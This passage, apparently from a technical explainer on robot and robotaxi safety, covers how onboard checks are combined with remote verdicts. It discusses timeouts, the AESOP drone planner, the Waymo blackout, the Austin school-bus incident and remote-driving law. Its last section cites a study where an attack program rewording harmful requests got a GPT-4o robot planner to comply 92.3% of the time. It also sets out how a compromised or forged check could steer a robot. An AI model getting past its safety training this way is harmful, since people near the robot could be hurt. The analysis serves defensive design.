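| Missing counts as "stop" | 4.5 | about 1,540 |

If the robot treats a late or missing verdict as "clear", it misses nearly three times as many hazards, even though nine out of ten verdicts still arrive on time. Nobody would notice this from the robot's behaviour, because it makes slightly fewer false stops than before. Treating a late or missing verdict as "stop" prevents 10 of these missed hazards but adds about 900 false stops, so it is better only if a missed hazard is more than about 90 times as bad as a false stop.

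At a cost ratio of 20, letting the local check decide alone can be the right policy on ordinary streets. Near the school, where 20% of proposals are unsafe, the break-even ratio falls to 19, so the robot should stop. The combiner needs a separate "no verdict" value, and the designer should choose a rule for handling it that suits the place and the hazard. The combiner should also log each use of that rule so that operators can spot a failing connection before it causes an accident.

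Verdicts rarely go missing at random, however. A remote model may take longer over a confusing scene, and confusing scenes are more often dangerous. In the likelihood-ratio rule, silence then becomes evidence with a factor of its own:

factor = (share of unsafe proposals with no verdict) / (share of safe proposals with no verdict)

If the remote service fails to answer in time for 20% of unsafe proposals and 10% of safe ones, a late or missing answer doubles the odds that the proposal is unsafe. The ratio at which the robot should stop on ordinary streets then falls from about 90 to about 45.

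### Keeping the options open while the model reasons

A robot can keep moving while it waits for the remote service's verdict, as long as it stays able to act on any likely answer. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, developed this idea into a method called AESOP and tested it on delivery drones.

Before a flight, AESOP stores embeddings of descriptions of ordinary past scenes. Embeddings are lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. During the flight, a small language model on the drone embeds a description of the current scene and compares it with the stored ones. If none is similar enough, the detector reports an anomaly. Naming the visible objects and computing the embedding took about 0.05 seconds on the drone's onboard computer.

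An anomaly isn't necessarily a hazard, so the drone sends a description of the scene to a larger language model, which chooses whether the drone should continue or go to one of several recovery regions. These are places or states in which the drone can remain safely, such as an alternative landing site or a holding area in the air.

The planner makes sure that the answer will still be usable when it arrives. It calculates a path to each recovery region, with the condition that all these paths begin with the same movements:

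uᵢ(s) = uⱼ(s) for every step s from t to t + K

Here uᵢ(s) and uⱼ(s) are the control commands at step s on the way to regions i and j, t is the current step, and K is the longest time the designer expects the language model to take. Each path must also reach its region within a longer period, T. While the drone waits, it follows the shared part of the paths, so it doesn't commit to any region. As time passes, the planner shortens the remaining shared part. When the answer comes, the drone takes the chosen branch or returns to its original route. In practice, it slows down during the wait, because a slower drone can still reach more places.

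In each of 500 simulated flights, an anomaly appeared at a random moment, and the language model's answer could take up to 1.5 seconds. AESOP reached the chosen recovery region every time. A planner that kept recovery paths available but assumed an immediate answer succeeded in only 23% of the flights, because the robot could no longer reach some regions after the delay. A planner that looked for a path only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%.

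The perfect result follows from the design. Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone reaches the chosen region if at least one recovery plan exists at the start, the drone moves as the planner's model predicts, and the answer arrives within K. The simulation shows how much a planner loses by ignoring the delay, but it doesn't show that the language model chooses well.

K was harder to choose on a real drone. Sinha and colleagues sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo over the network and measured a mean response time of 3.1 seconds. They set K at 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of the responses. No answers were late in the test flights, but one query in 20 would still be late at that setting. If delays are independent, a drone that sends 20 queries has a 64% chance of at least one late answer. The proof does not cover late answers, and Sinha and colleagues leave the choice of a fallback to future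 work. A fallback would fit naturally into AESOP because every recovery path is still available when K runs out, so the drone could take one that the designer chose in advance.

A more accurate model may also be too slow. In a separate test on written air-taxi scenarios, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones when it reasoned step by step, compared with 82% and 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-4 took almost 19 seconds on average to answer a query from the drone, which planned only 10 seconds ahead. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may be both faster and more accurate. The designer still has to measure the slowest response times, because the average is a poor guide to K.

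A large K can force the delivery robot to slow down. Suppose it detects an odd grey patch 5 metres ahead and requests a verdict that may take 4.3 seconds. At its full speed of 2.2 metres per second, it would need about 11 metres to wait that long and then brake. At 1 metre per second, it would need less than 5 metres and could still stop before the patch. If the patch turns out to be ordinary sidewalk, the robot loses a few seconds by slowing down but doesn't have to halt.

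Like HD-Guard, AESOP consults its slower model only about scenes that its fast detector flags, so a designer can't rely on the slower model to catch what the detector misses. For the real drone, Sinha and colleagues set the detector to catch at least 90% of the anomalies in their calibration data.

Later designs protect the robot from a slow model in other ways. NavGPT-3's protective monitor, for example, can stop the robot without waiting for the language model. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a concept for a hospital robot whose safety monitor runs on board and alerts staff directly. A separate server only stores data, reviews past cases and updates the monitor, so a lost connection delays updates but not alarms. However, the server can't prevent a mistake as it happens, and the concept has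 not yet been tested in experiments.

### The San Francisco power outage

Late remote answers contributed to a citywide problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's robotaxis began stopping at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

*Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the day, explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm first. On an ordinary day, one failed light produces a few requests. That Saturday, lights failed across the city, and Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Requests spiked, assistants fell behind, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion.

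Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds details about the evening from Mayor Daniel Lurie's text messages. At 4 p.m., Waymo told the press that its cars were still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m., Lurie texted the company's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., and at 8:24 p.m. the chief executive replied that every car had pulled over or was heading back to base.

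City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The county transportation authority (SFCTA) instead describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. That is probably also a count of stoppages, with some cars stopping more than once, since Waymo had only a little over 800 cars in the Bay Area (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. SFCTA also reports that robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire.

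The 7,000 crossings don't show how well the cars performed. Waymo doesn't say how many of the crossings followed a long wait, and some stoppages may have happened in traffic jams rather than at dark signals, so dividing stoppages by crossings would not give a failure rate.

The cause is also less certain than Waymo's account suggests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which would have kept some cars from reaching an assistant. Waymo mentions only the backlog. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* considers both explanations and offers two more as speculation: the cars may have rejected the assistants' recommendations, or Waymo may have managed its queue poorly. Smith also noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free certain cars first.

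Waymo's cars could already cross junctions with dead traffic lights without help, but the company had added human confirmation as a precaution during its early deployment. This worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, a single outage made many cars need confirmation at once, which overloaded the people who provided it. This resembles a common-cause failure, except that the shared cause increased demand for confirmations instead of disabling several components.

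Waymo responded mainly by making its cars less dependent on the remote verdict. It began sending them information about regional power outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and update its first-responder training. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the same report, the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

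Both remedies have limits. Giving a car information about outages helps only with emergencies that the company has anticipated. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Late answers may not have contributed to that incident. Backup assistants would help with any kind of emergency, but only while the network works.

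### How a queue of requests gets out of hand

A remote service can answer quickly for months and then fail within minutes. Waymo told Markey that it has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time. Suppose that each needs 20 seconds per request. Together they can handle

70 × 60/20 = 210 requests a minute

The assistants can just keep up with 200 requests a minute. If a blackout raises the load to 400 a minute, the backlog grows by 190 every minute and reaches 950 requests after five minutes. A car that sends a request then waits about four and a half minutes before anyone opens it. If the load then falls to 100 a minute, the assistants need almost nine more minutes to clear the backlog. Only the number of assistants comes from Waymo, so these figures illustrate how a queue behaves and don't reconstruct the December outage.

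An overloaded service that answers the oldest request first can become useless when requests expire. Suppose each request expires after one minute. Once the overload has lasted about 66 seconds, the wait is more than a minute, and every new request expires before an assistant reaches it. All 70 assistants then spend their time on expired requests. If the software deletes expired requests, the assistants can still answer about half of the new ones in time, and the other cars use their fallback.

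Cars can also reduce the load by withdrawing requests that they have settled themselves. If they withdrew 60% of the 400 requests a minute before anyone opened them, 160 a minute would remain, which 70 assistants could handle. A car that repeats an unanswered request without cancelling the first adds to the load, and as the queue gets longer, more requests go unanswered long enough to be repeated.

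Some requests should be handled before others that arrived earlier. A car blocking a fire station is more urgent than one waiting in a parking space, and freeing the car at the front of a jam may allow five others to move. The software can sort requests by these consequences, but it needs data from the whole fleet to do so.

Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, when necessary, brings in more of them, transfers requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the fleet limits future requests but doesn't help the cars already on the road. A company therefore has to base its fleet limit on how many cars might need help at once in a bad hour, which can be far more than the average.

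### Choosing a fallback

Waiting in place is the simplest fallback, but in a traffic lane it can endanger or delay other people. Smith says a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't count as level 4 under the J3016 automation standard, which requires level 4 vehicles to reach a minimal risk condition by themselves. He would classify such a car as level 3, where the system may rely on a person to take over. He has also campaigned for J3016 to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

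Long waits also use up energy. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Traffic caused the delay, not a missing verdict, but a car waiting for a verdict could also run down its battery.

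The robot can instead continue slowly under the local check alone, as a delivery robot might when halfway across a road. This works for hazards that onboard sensors can measure. It is a poor choice if the robot requested help because it couldn't understand the scene, since the local check can't resolve that problem.

Pulling over is the usual choice for road vehicles. If Waymo's cars lose contact with their remote assistants, they are meant to keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Zoox's cars can also pull over without a connection. Motional's cars typically stop or slow to a very low speed before they request help, and if the connection then fails, they hold or move to a safe position. When remote advice can't resolve the situation, Motional may send staff to the car. These are the companies' descriptions of their designs, and none includes test results for a lost connection.

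A fallback that is safe for one vehicle may not work for hundreds. A single robotaxi can usually find a gap at the kerb, but in a blackout the gaps fill up and the remaining cars stay in the traffic lanes. The company also needs enough people to collect vehicles that can't move. Its emergency plan should cover a whole neighbourhood of stranded cars, including who clears the routes to hospitals and fire stations first.

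Pulling over can also injure someone, because it requires the car to move. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by General Motors' Cruise dragged a pedestrian. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, as Cyprus Mail recounts. A pull-over manoeuvre will drag a person the same way if it begins while they are trapped under the car. The manoeuvre may be a sensible response to a lost connection or a minor scrape, but the planner has to confirm first that nobody is underneath.

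A remote verdict may come too late to show whether the car can move without hurting anyone. Waymo told Markey that a collision alert reaches its staff in about 100 milliseconds, but that the car is designed to pull over with or without their confirmation. A person needs longer than 100 milliseconds to look through the cameras, so the onboard system has to establish that moving is safe before the car pulls over. Waymo doesn't explain in its letter how the system does this. A more cautious rule would keep the car still after any contact that might involve a person, until its own sensors or someone looking at the scene could rule out a trapped victim. The car might block a lane unnecessarily for several minutes, but that is far less harmful than dragging someone along the road.

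## What happens when the remote answer is wrong?

A remote answer can arrive on time and still be wrong. A human assistant or a cloud model can misread a picture or misunderstand the question. Robotaxi companies rely on the onboard system to refuse dangerous advice. This works best when the advice is a path, because the car can compare it with what its sensors detect. It may not work when the car has asked for a fact that it couldn't establish alone.

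### How robotaxi companies divide authority

In February 2026, Senator Markey asked the seven companies about delay. He also asked whether their remote assistants only advise a vehicle or can change its path, and whether the assistants ever drive it. The table summarises the companies' replies.

| Company | What an assistant can do | What the onboard system does with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so |
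| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the vehicle proposes | Must validate and approve it, and can reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Evaluates the scene again at the moment of execution |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Overrides input that could create a safety risk |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car a short distance and, as a last resort, drive it | Grants direct control and enforces a speed limit |
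| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Can reject advice, and refuses unsafe paths |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Decides whether and how to follow the guidance |

May Mobility's system has to approve every suggestion, so it should never act on an unchecked one. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) instead describes advice that the company's cars can "use or reject". If that doesn't require a check, a car could follow advice it had no way to verify. The difference may be only in the wording, since Waymo also told Markey that its cars keep validating suggestions as they drive.

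According to Motional, the car sends a remote assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant might suggest two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. The onboard system evaluates the road again during the manoeuvre, so it can detect if a gap has closed since the assistant looked.

In an example Waymo gave Markey, an assistant suggested a route, but the car detected a cyclist about to enter it and waited. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, then rejoined the road at the assistant's suggestion. Waymo chose the example, so it doesn't show how often cars catch a bad suggestion. The car could catch this one because the assistant had proposed a movement and the car's sensors could detect what made it dangerous.

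Markey also asked for details of any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question. Interiano, writing for Aurora, answered only that its specialists don't operate the trucks. Zoox referred Markey to its crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Crash reports are a poor way to find wrong answers, because a car can follow a wrong answer and break the law without crashing.

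### The school bus in Austin

Texas drivers must stop and remain stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove on after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

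At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, the bus had stopped to pick up students in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, which has a 35 mph limit and no central divider. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The Waymo car, with nobody on board, came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

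The Waymo car sent the remote service the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the car on the right before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. No crash occurred.

The car had stopped correctly and should have waited until the bus retracted its stop arms, but it drove on after the remote service answered "clear." A combiner that let either check stop the car would have kept it waiting if the onboard software treated its own halt as a "stop" verdict. If the halt was only a pause while the car waited for help, the combiner had no onboard verdict to apply.

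Five other vehicles passed the bus that morning, presumably with people at the wheel. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who was confident that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. He said human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. That total doesn't show that Waymo's cars do better, because they are only a small part of the city's traffic. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of times its vehicles met a stopped bus.

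### Two routes to the same violation

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses since September 2025, and the company traced those earlier violations to its onboard software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to make room.

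Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. The new software no longer prioritizes making way for another vehicle over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the original fault and no collisions.

The incident on East Oltorf Street came eight weeks after the update. The same violation can therefore begin with an onboard mistake or a remote one, and fixing the onboard software doesn't prevent remote mistakes. A company that counts violations without recording their causes could wrongly conclude that its software fix had failed, when the remaining cases came from its remote assistants. It could also blame the assistants for a fault that was still in the software.

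It isn't yet clear which explanation fits most of the later cases. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026, because most of the incidents had happened after the company completed the update. The regulator wants to determine what caused the incidents and whether the update was adequate. The article doesn't separate the incidents that followed a remote answer from the rest.

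Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, and the period includes the summer holidays, when school buses make far fewer stops.

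The NTSB has not determined the probable cause of the January incident. It has added an incident on 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The investigation began in January 2026 and CBS News expected it to take 12 to 14 months, so the final findings may not appear until early 2027.

### Why the car may have been unable to refuse

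Waymo told Markey that its cars refuse unsafe path suggestions. The assistant in Austin answered "No" to a question about the bus rather than suggesting a path, so the car may have had no basis for refusing the answer. This is an inference, because the NTSB's account doesn't cover how the software used the answer.

Suppose the software has two rules: wait for a school bus with active signals, and otherwise proceed when the lane is free. A wrong answer could then lead to the violation as follows:

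1. The onboard system detects what may be a school bus with active signals, but it isn't certain, so the car stops.
2. The car sends the question to the remote service.
3. The assistant answers "No", and the software records that there is no school bus with active signals.
4. The rule about school buses no longer applies, so the planner proposes driving on.
5. The local check compares the proposal with its sensor readings, finds the lane free and clears it.

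The local check can still reject the movement at the last step. But only the bus's signals make the movement wrong, and the software has already recorded that there are none. The November update wouldn't help either, because it makes the car stay stopped for a school bus with active signals, and the software has accepted that no such bus is present.

Another possibility is that the onboard system had strong evidence of the flashing lights, but the combiner let the remote answer override it. In that case, the car could detect the mistake but followed a bad precedence rule. The first explanation calls for better perception or a more reliable remote answer, while the second requires the designer to change which system prevails.

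Dividing authority by subject has the same weakness. If the remote service alone judges hazards that depend on meaning, the local check can't catch the ones the service misses.

A car that follows a wrong answer still has some protection. Waymo told NHTSA that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional while its cars passed buses. But drivers have to stop for school buses even when no child is visible, because a child may step out from in front of the bus. On a narrow street, the child might appear one metre from the car's path and, running at 3 metres per second, reach it in a third of a second. A car going 20 mph would travel 3 metres in that time, but it needs about 7.5 metres to stop if it reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so even good collision avoidance can't fully replace waiting.

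### How much doubt does the case justify?

All seven companies assured the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and the Office concluded that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The incident does contradict that broad assurance, since a Waymo car followed advice that led it past children boarding a bus. It is weaker evidence against the narrower promise to refuse paths that would hit something, because nothing was in the car's path. It is also weak evidence about the other six companies, whose systems may handle remote answers differently.

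Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". A car can detect a conflict only with what it has perceived correctly. If it requests guidance because it can't interpret the scene, a wrong answer may not conflict with anything it has perceived.

Tesla's published letter doesn't explicitly give the assurance. It describes a "safety envelope" for remote actions, with limits on speed and acceleration and checks on the connection and the vehicle's health. Markey's staff also sent the companies follow-up questions, so Tesla may have given the assurance in its answers.

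Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The NTSB places the assistant in Michigan, so the assistant was not one of Waymo's overseas staff, who need only a local licence. Delay is also an unlikely explanation. The car sent its question after it had stopped for the bus, and the stop arms were still out when it drove away. An old picture could have misled the assistant only if it dated from before the signals came on. The office's remaining question is why the car followed the advice, which the inference above may explain.

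### Treating the answer as evidence

The combiner can limit the harm from wrong answers by updating the onboard estimate instead of replacing it with the assistant's answer. The likelihood-ratio rule gives how much a single "No" should change that estimate.

Suppose remote assistants answer the school-bus question correctly 98% of the time, whether or not the signals are active. A "No" answer then multiplies the odds that the signals are active by 0.02/0.98, or about 0.02. If the onboard system had estimated a 90% chance that the signals were active, the odds fall from 9 to 0.18. That is still a 16% chance, so driving on would be reckless.

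| Onboard estimate that signals are active | Chance after a remote "No" | Wait if the cost ratio exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 49 |
| 90% | 16% | about 5.4 |
| 99% | 67% | about 0.5 |

The cost ratio here compares passing a bus illegally with waiting needlessly. A needless wait at a bus stop may last only half a minute, so a designer could reasonably set the ratio at 1,000. If the remote assistant is right 98% of the time, one "No" should then release the car only if the onboard system had already put the chance of active signals below about 5%. That "No" isn't enough to overrule a car that has good reason to think it is facing a school bus.

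The answer should count for less if the assistant and the car are likely to make the same mistake. The same is true of a second assistant's answer if that assistant is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. In the 90% case, an independent second "No" would reduce the chance of active signals from 16% to 0.4%. If the second assistant sees the same picture and repeats 80% of the first one's mistakes, the chance would fall only to 13%.

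A simpler rule treats the two possible answers differently. A "Yes" takes effect immediately and keeps the car stopped. A "No" lets the car move only if the onboard system also detects no flashing lights or stop arm for several seconds. The car will sometimes be left waiting behind a bus with a stuck stop arm, so it needs a way to escalate the problem to a more senior assistant or to staff nearby. But the default error becomes a delay, which an assistant can correct later, whereas a wrong "No" can't be corrected once the car has driven past the children.

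The same approach would be too restrictive for many other questions. A car doesn't need an elaborate check before accepting an answer about whether a passenger has left rubbish on the seat. Waymo's assistants answer such questions and also suggest paths around obstacles, so the designer can require more evidence for an answer that lets the car move in traffic than for one that only affects cleaning.

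### Asking a question that is harder to get wrong

The car in Austin asked a single question about whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. When the assistant answered "no", the car couldn't tell whether that meant a different kind of vehicle or a school bus with its signals off. If it had asked about the vehicle and the signals separately, it could have compared each answer with its own observations. If the assistant had then answered "not a school bus" about a vehicle that the onboard software had confidently classified as one, the car could have detected the disagreement before it moved.

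An assistant could also mark the stop arm or the lights in the picture, or choose "I can't tell". If the system offers only "Yes" and "No", an unsure assistant has to guess, and the car receives the guess as if the assistant were sure. The NTSB's account doesn't specify which answers were available in Austin.

A still picture can also mislead, because a flashing lamp is dark part of the time and may appear unlit. A few seconds of video would show the flashing. Four vehicles had already passed the bus when the assistant replied, and someone who saw them might have assumed that there was no reason to stop. The preliminary account doesn't indicate whether the assistant saw video or noticed the passing vehicles, so these are only possible causes for investigators to examine.

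Companies can try to make the assistants more reliable. Waymo certifies each assistant for particular types of request, measures correctness and handling time, and immediately withdraws certification after a mistake until the assistant completes more training. This should help if the assistant was careless or poorly trained. It won't help much if the question is confusing, because it will confuse the next assistant too. Measuring handling time could also encourage assistants to answer before they are sure.

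May Mobility reviews its records for sessions that its remote assistants could have handled better. It then builds a training simulation of the event, counsels the assistant individually, and dismisses assistants whose problems persist or are severe enough. Engineers could also use the simulation to test the onboard system by replaying the scene with a deliberately wrong answer. If the car moved, that would show that it depends dangerously on the assistant, even if the real answer had been right.

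A wrong answer can affect later trips if a company trains its software on it. Motional told Markey that plans reviewed by its assistants, together with data from the vehicle, can become "high-confidence training data". Such training can reduce the need for help. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026, a drop the company attributes to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. But if an approval was wrong and nobody noticed, the onboard software could learn the same mistake. Before adding an approved plan to the training data, a company could have someone who hasn't seen the original answer judge the scene again.

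### What a speed limit does for remote driving

A wrong remote answer can move a car more directly if the assistant is driving it. Tesla's assistants can take control when other options have failed, which lets the company move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Elsewhere, Tesla's letter gives a stricter condition, that the car must be stopped when direct control begins.

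Waymo has a narrower tool for moving a stopped car from the adjacent lane onto the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained assistant can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

A speed limit reduces the damage from a mistake. A car has about 12 times as much kinetic energy at 35 mph as at 10 mph, and 25 times as much at 10 mph as at 2 mph. A lower speed also gives the assistant more room to correct an error. Suppose the picture and the stop command together take 0.3 seconds to travel, the assistant needs one second to react, and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car would travel about 7.8 metres before stopping from 10 mph, and 1.2 metres from 2 mph. Tesla's actual distances may differ.

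The speed limit doesn't prevent an assistant from making a wrong decision. At 10 mph, a car can still hit a fence or a person standing beside it, and even at 2 mph it can run over someone who has fallen under the wheels. An assistant can also drive a car slowly onto a railway crossing. Preventing these errors requires an onboard check that can stop the car during remote driving. Tesla's letter doesn't list obstacle detection among its examples of conditions for direct control, so it is unclear whether the onboard system can overrule an assistant who drives towards an obstacle.

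Moving slowly can also be dangerous on a busy road. A car that has to travel 10 metres to get out of traffic needs about 11 seconds at 2 mph and just over 2 seconds at 10 mph. The 2 mph limit protects people near the car, while the 10 mph limit gives other vehicles less time to hit it. Waymo's fixed steering angles reduce the number of ways an assistant can steer wrongly, but they also make the tool useless if something is blocking the intended route.

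### Who has the last word in law

Some laws specify whether a machine must obey a remote person. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle remotely. Section 1e requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must instead enter a minimal risk condition. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle at any time, which also puts it into that condition. Either the vehicle or the supervisor can therefore stop the journey, but the supervisor can't force the vehicle to make a movement it has identified as dangerous.

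This is stricter than a general option to reject advice, because the vehicle has a duty to check and refuse. It still wouldn't guarantee the right result in a case like Austin. If the vehicle accepted a false answer about the bus, its check could find that the manoeuvre endangered nobody. Section 1e also requires the vehicle to follow traffic rules by itself, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to use a remote answer as an excuse. But if the vehicle's software wrongly registers the signals as off, it will also classify the manoeuvre as legal.

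The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which set 20 January 2027 as its application date, limits the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine, such as a driverless warehouse vehicle, to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor can't steer the machine through its ordinary work, which removes many opportunities for a wrong command. Starting remains a risk, because a supervisor who wrongly believes the area is empty can restart the machine beside someone the camera doesn't show.

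## What changes when someone attacks one of the checks?

A forged message can mislead a robot just as an assistant's honest mistake can. But a company can measure how often honest mistakes occur, while an attacker can target the cases where an error would do the most harm. The designer therefore also needs to know how much damage each check could do if it were always wrong.

### Why error rates stop being a guide to trust

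A miss rate is an average over the hazards in a test. The invented robot's local check misses 20% of hazards overall. Under the earlier split by subject, it misses 1% of clearance hazards and 96% of hazards that depend on meaning. An attacker who learns this can present the robot with only the second kind, which raises the check's miss rate from 20% to 96% without changing its software or its test score.

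An attack can change a language model's behavior just as sharply. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave a robot planner based on GPT-4o harmful tasks such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person. The planner complied with 1.3% of the plain requests, but with 92.3% after an attack program reworded them to get past the model's safety training. These figures are for a planner, but a remote language model that judges proposals could have the same weakness if an attacker's text can reach it.

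Any error rate measured under attack depends on what the attacker knows. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, distinguish attackers who know the whole system, those who know part of it, and those who can only speak or write to the robot. They consider partial knowledge both realistic and dangerous, because an attacker can get it from public documentation. They also point out that a command to move forward is harmless in open space but catastrophic near a cliff, so a filter that checks only the wording of a command can't determine whether it is safe.

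Under the likelihood-ratio rule, a "clear" from the healthy remote service divides the odds of danger by about 20. If there is a 10% chance that an attacker has made the service return "clear" every time, the same verdict divides the odds by only about 7. Testing the service's accuracy cannot reveal the probability of such an attack, so it is safer to start from the worst case.

### What one compromised check can force

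The table below shows the worst results, per 10,000 proposals, when an attacker controls one check and the other works normally. The last row uses the earlier division of authority, in which the local check assesses clearance and the remote service assesses meaning.

| Rule | Missed hazards if the remote service always clears | Missed hazards if the local check always clears | False stops if the remote service always stops | False stops if the local check always stops |
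|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either can stop | 100 | 25 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Remote service decides | 500 | 25 | 9,500 | 190 |
| Local check decides | 100 | 500 | 475 | 9,500 |
| Both must say stop | 500 | 500 | 475 | 190 |
| Each decides its own subject | 104 | 405 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

If either check can stop the robot, a remote service that always returns "clear" leaves 100 hazards missed, the same number as with no remote service. If the remote verdict is final, the robot misses all 500 hazards. Dividing authority by subject protects almost as well as "either can stop" when the remote service is compromised, but much worse when the local check is compromised, because the remote service has no authority over clearance.

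No rule in the table prevents both kinds of harm. If the robot stops whenever the checks disagree, an attacker who compromises one check can halt it at will, and if it moves instead, the attacker can release it into danger. Giving one check precedence means that an attacker who compromises the other can't do either, but it also makes the robot depend entirely on that one check.

An attacker can do this damage by falsifying only 95 of the remote service's verdicts. Under "either can stop", those are the only "stop" verdicts that prevent a hazard the local check would miss. Changing them to "clear" produces the full 100 missed hazards, but the service's total stops fall only from 665 to 570, which operators could mistake for a week with fewer hazards.

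The protection also depends on keeping the local check sensitive. Suppose engineers rely on the remote service to catch most hazards and relax the local check to avoid needless pauses, so that it misses 40% of hazards. The pair then misses 10 hazards in normal operation, but 200 if the remote service always returns "clear". A designer worried about attack should tune the local check as if it might have to work alone.

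### Forged and replayed verdicts

An attacker with access to the network might send the robot a false "clear" or alter a genuine verdict in transit. A digital signature lets the robot detect both. The remote service calculates the signature from the message and a secret key, and the robot verifies it with the matching public key. If anyone changes the message, the verification fails. A valid signature shows that the verdict came from the service, but the verdict may still be wrong.

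A genuine signature doesn't prevent replay, in which an attacker records a "clear" at one driveway and sends it again at the next. The service therefore has to sign more than the verdict. The signed message should also contain:

- the identity of the robot
- a fingerprint of the exact movement, so that nobody can swap in another movement after the check
- the time of the image and the verdict's expiry time
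- a random number that the robot created for this request and will use only once

The robot accepts the verdict only if the signature is valid, every item matches an open request and the verdict has not expired. It then closes the request, so a second copy of the message has no effect. The expiry time has to be inside the signed message, or an attacker could extend it.

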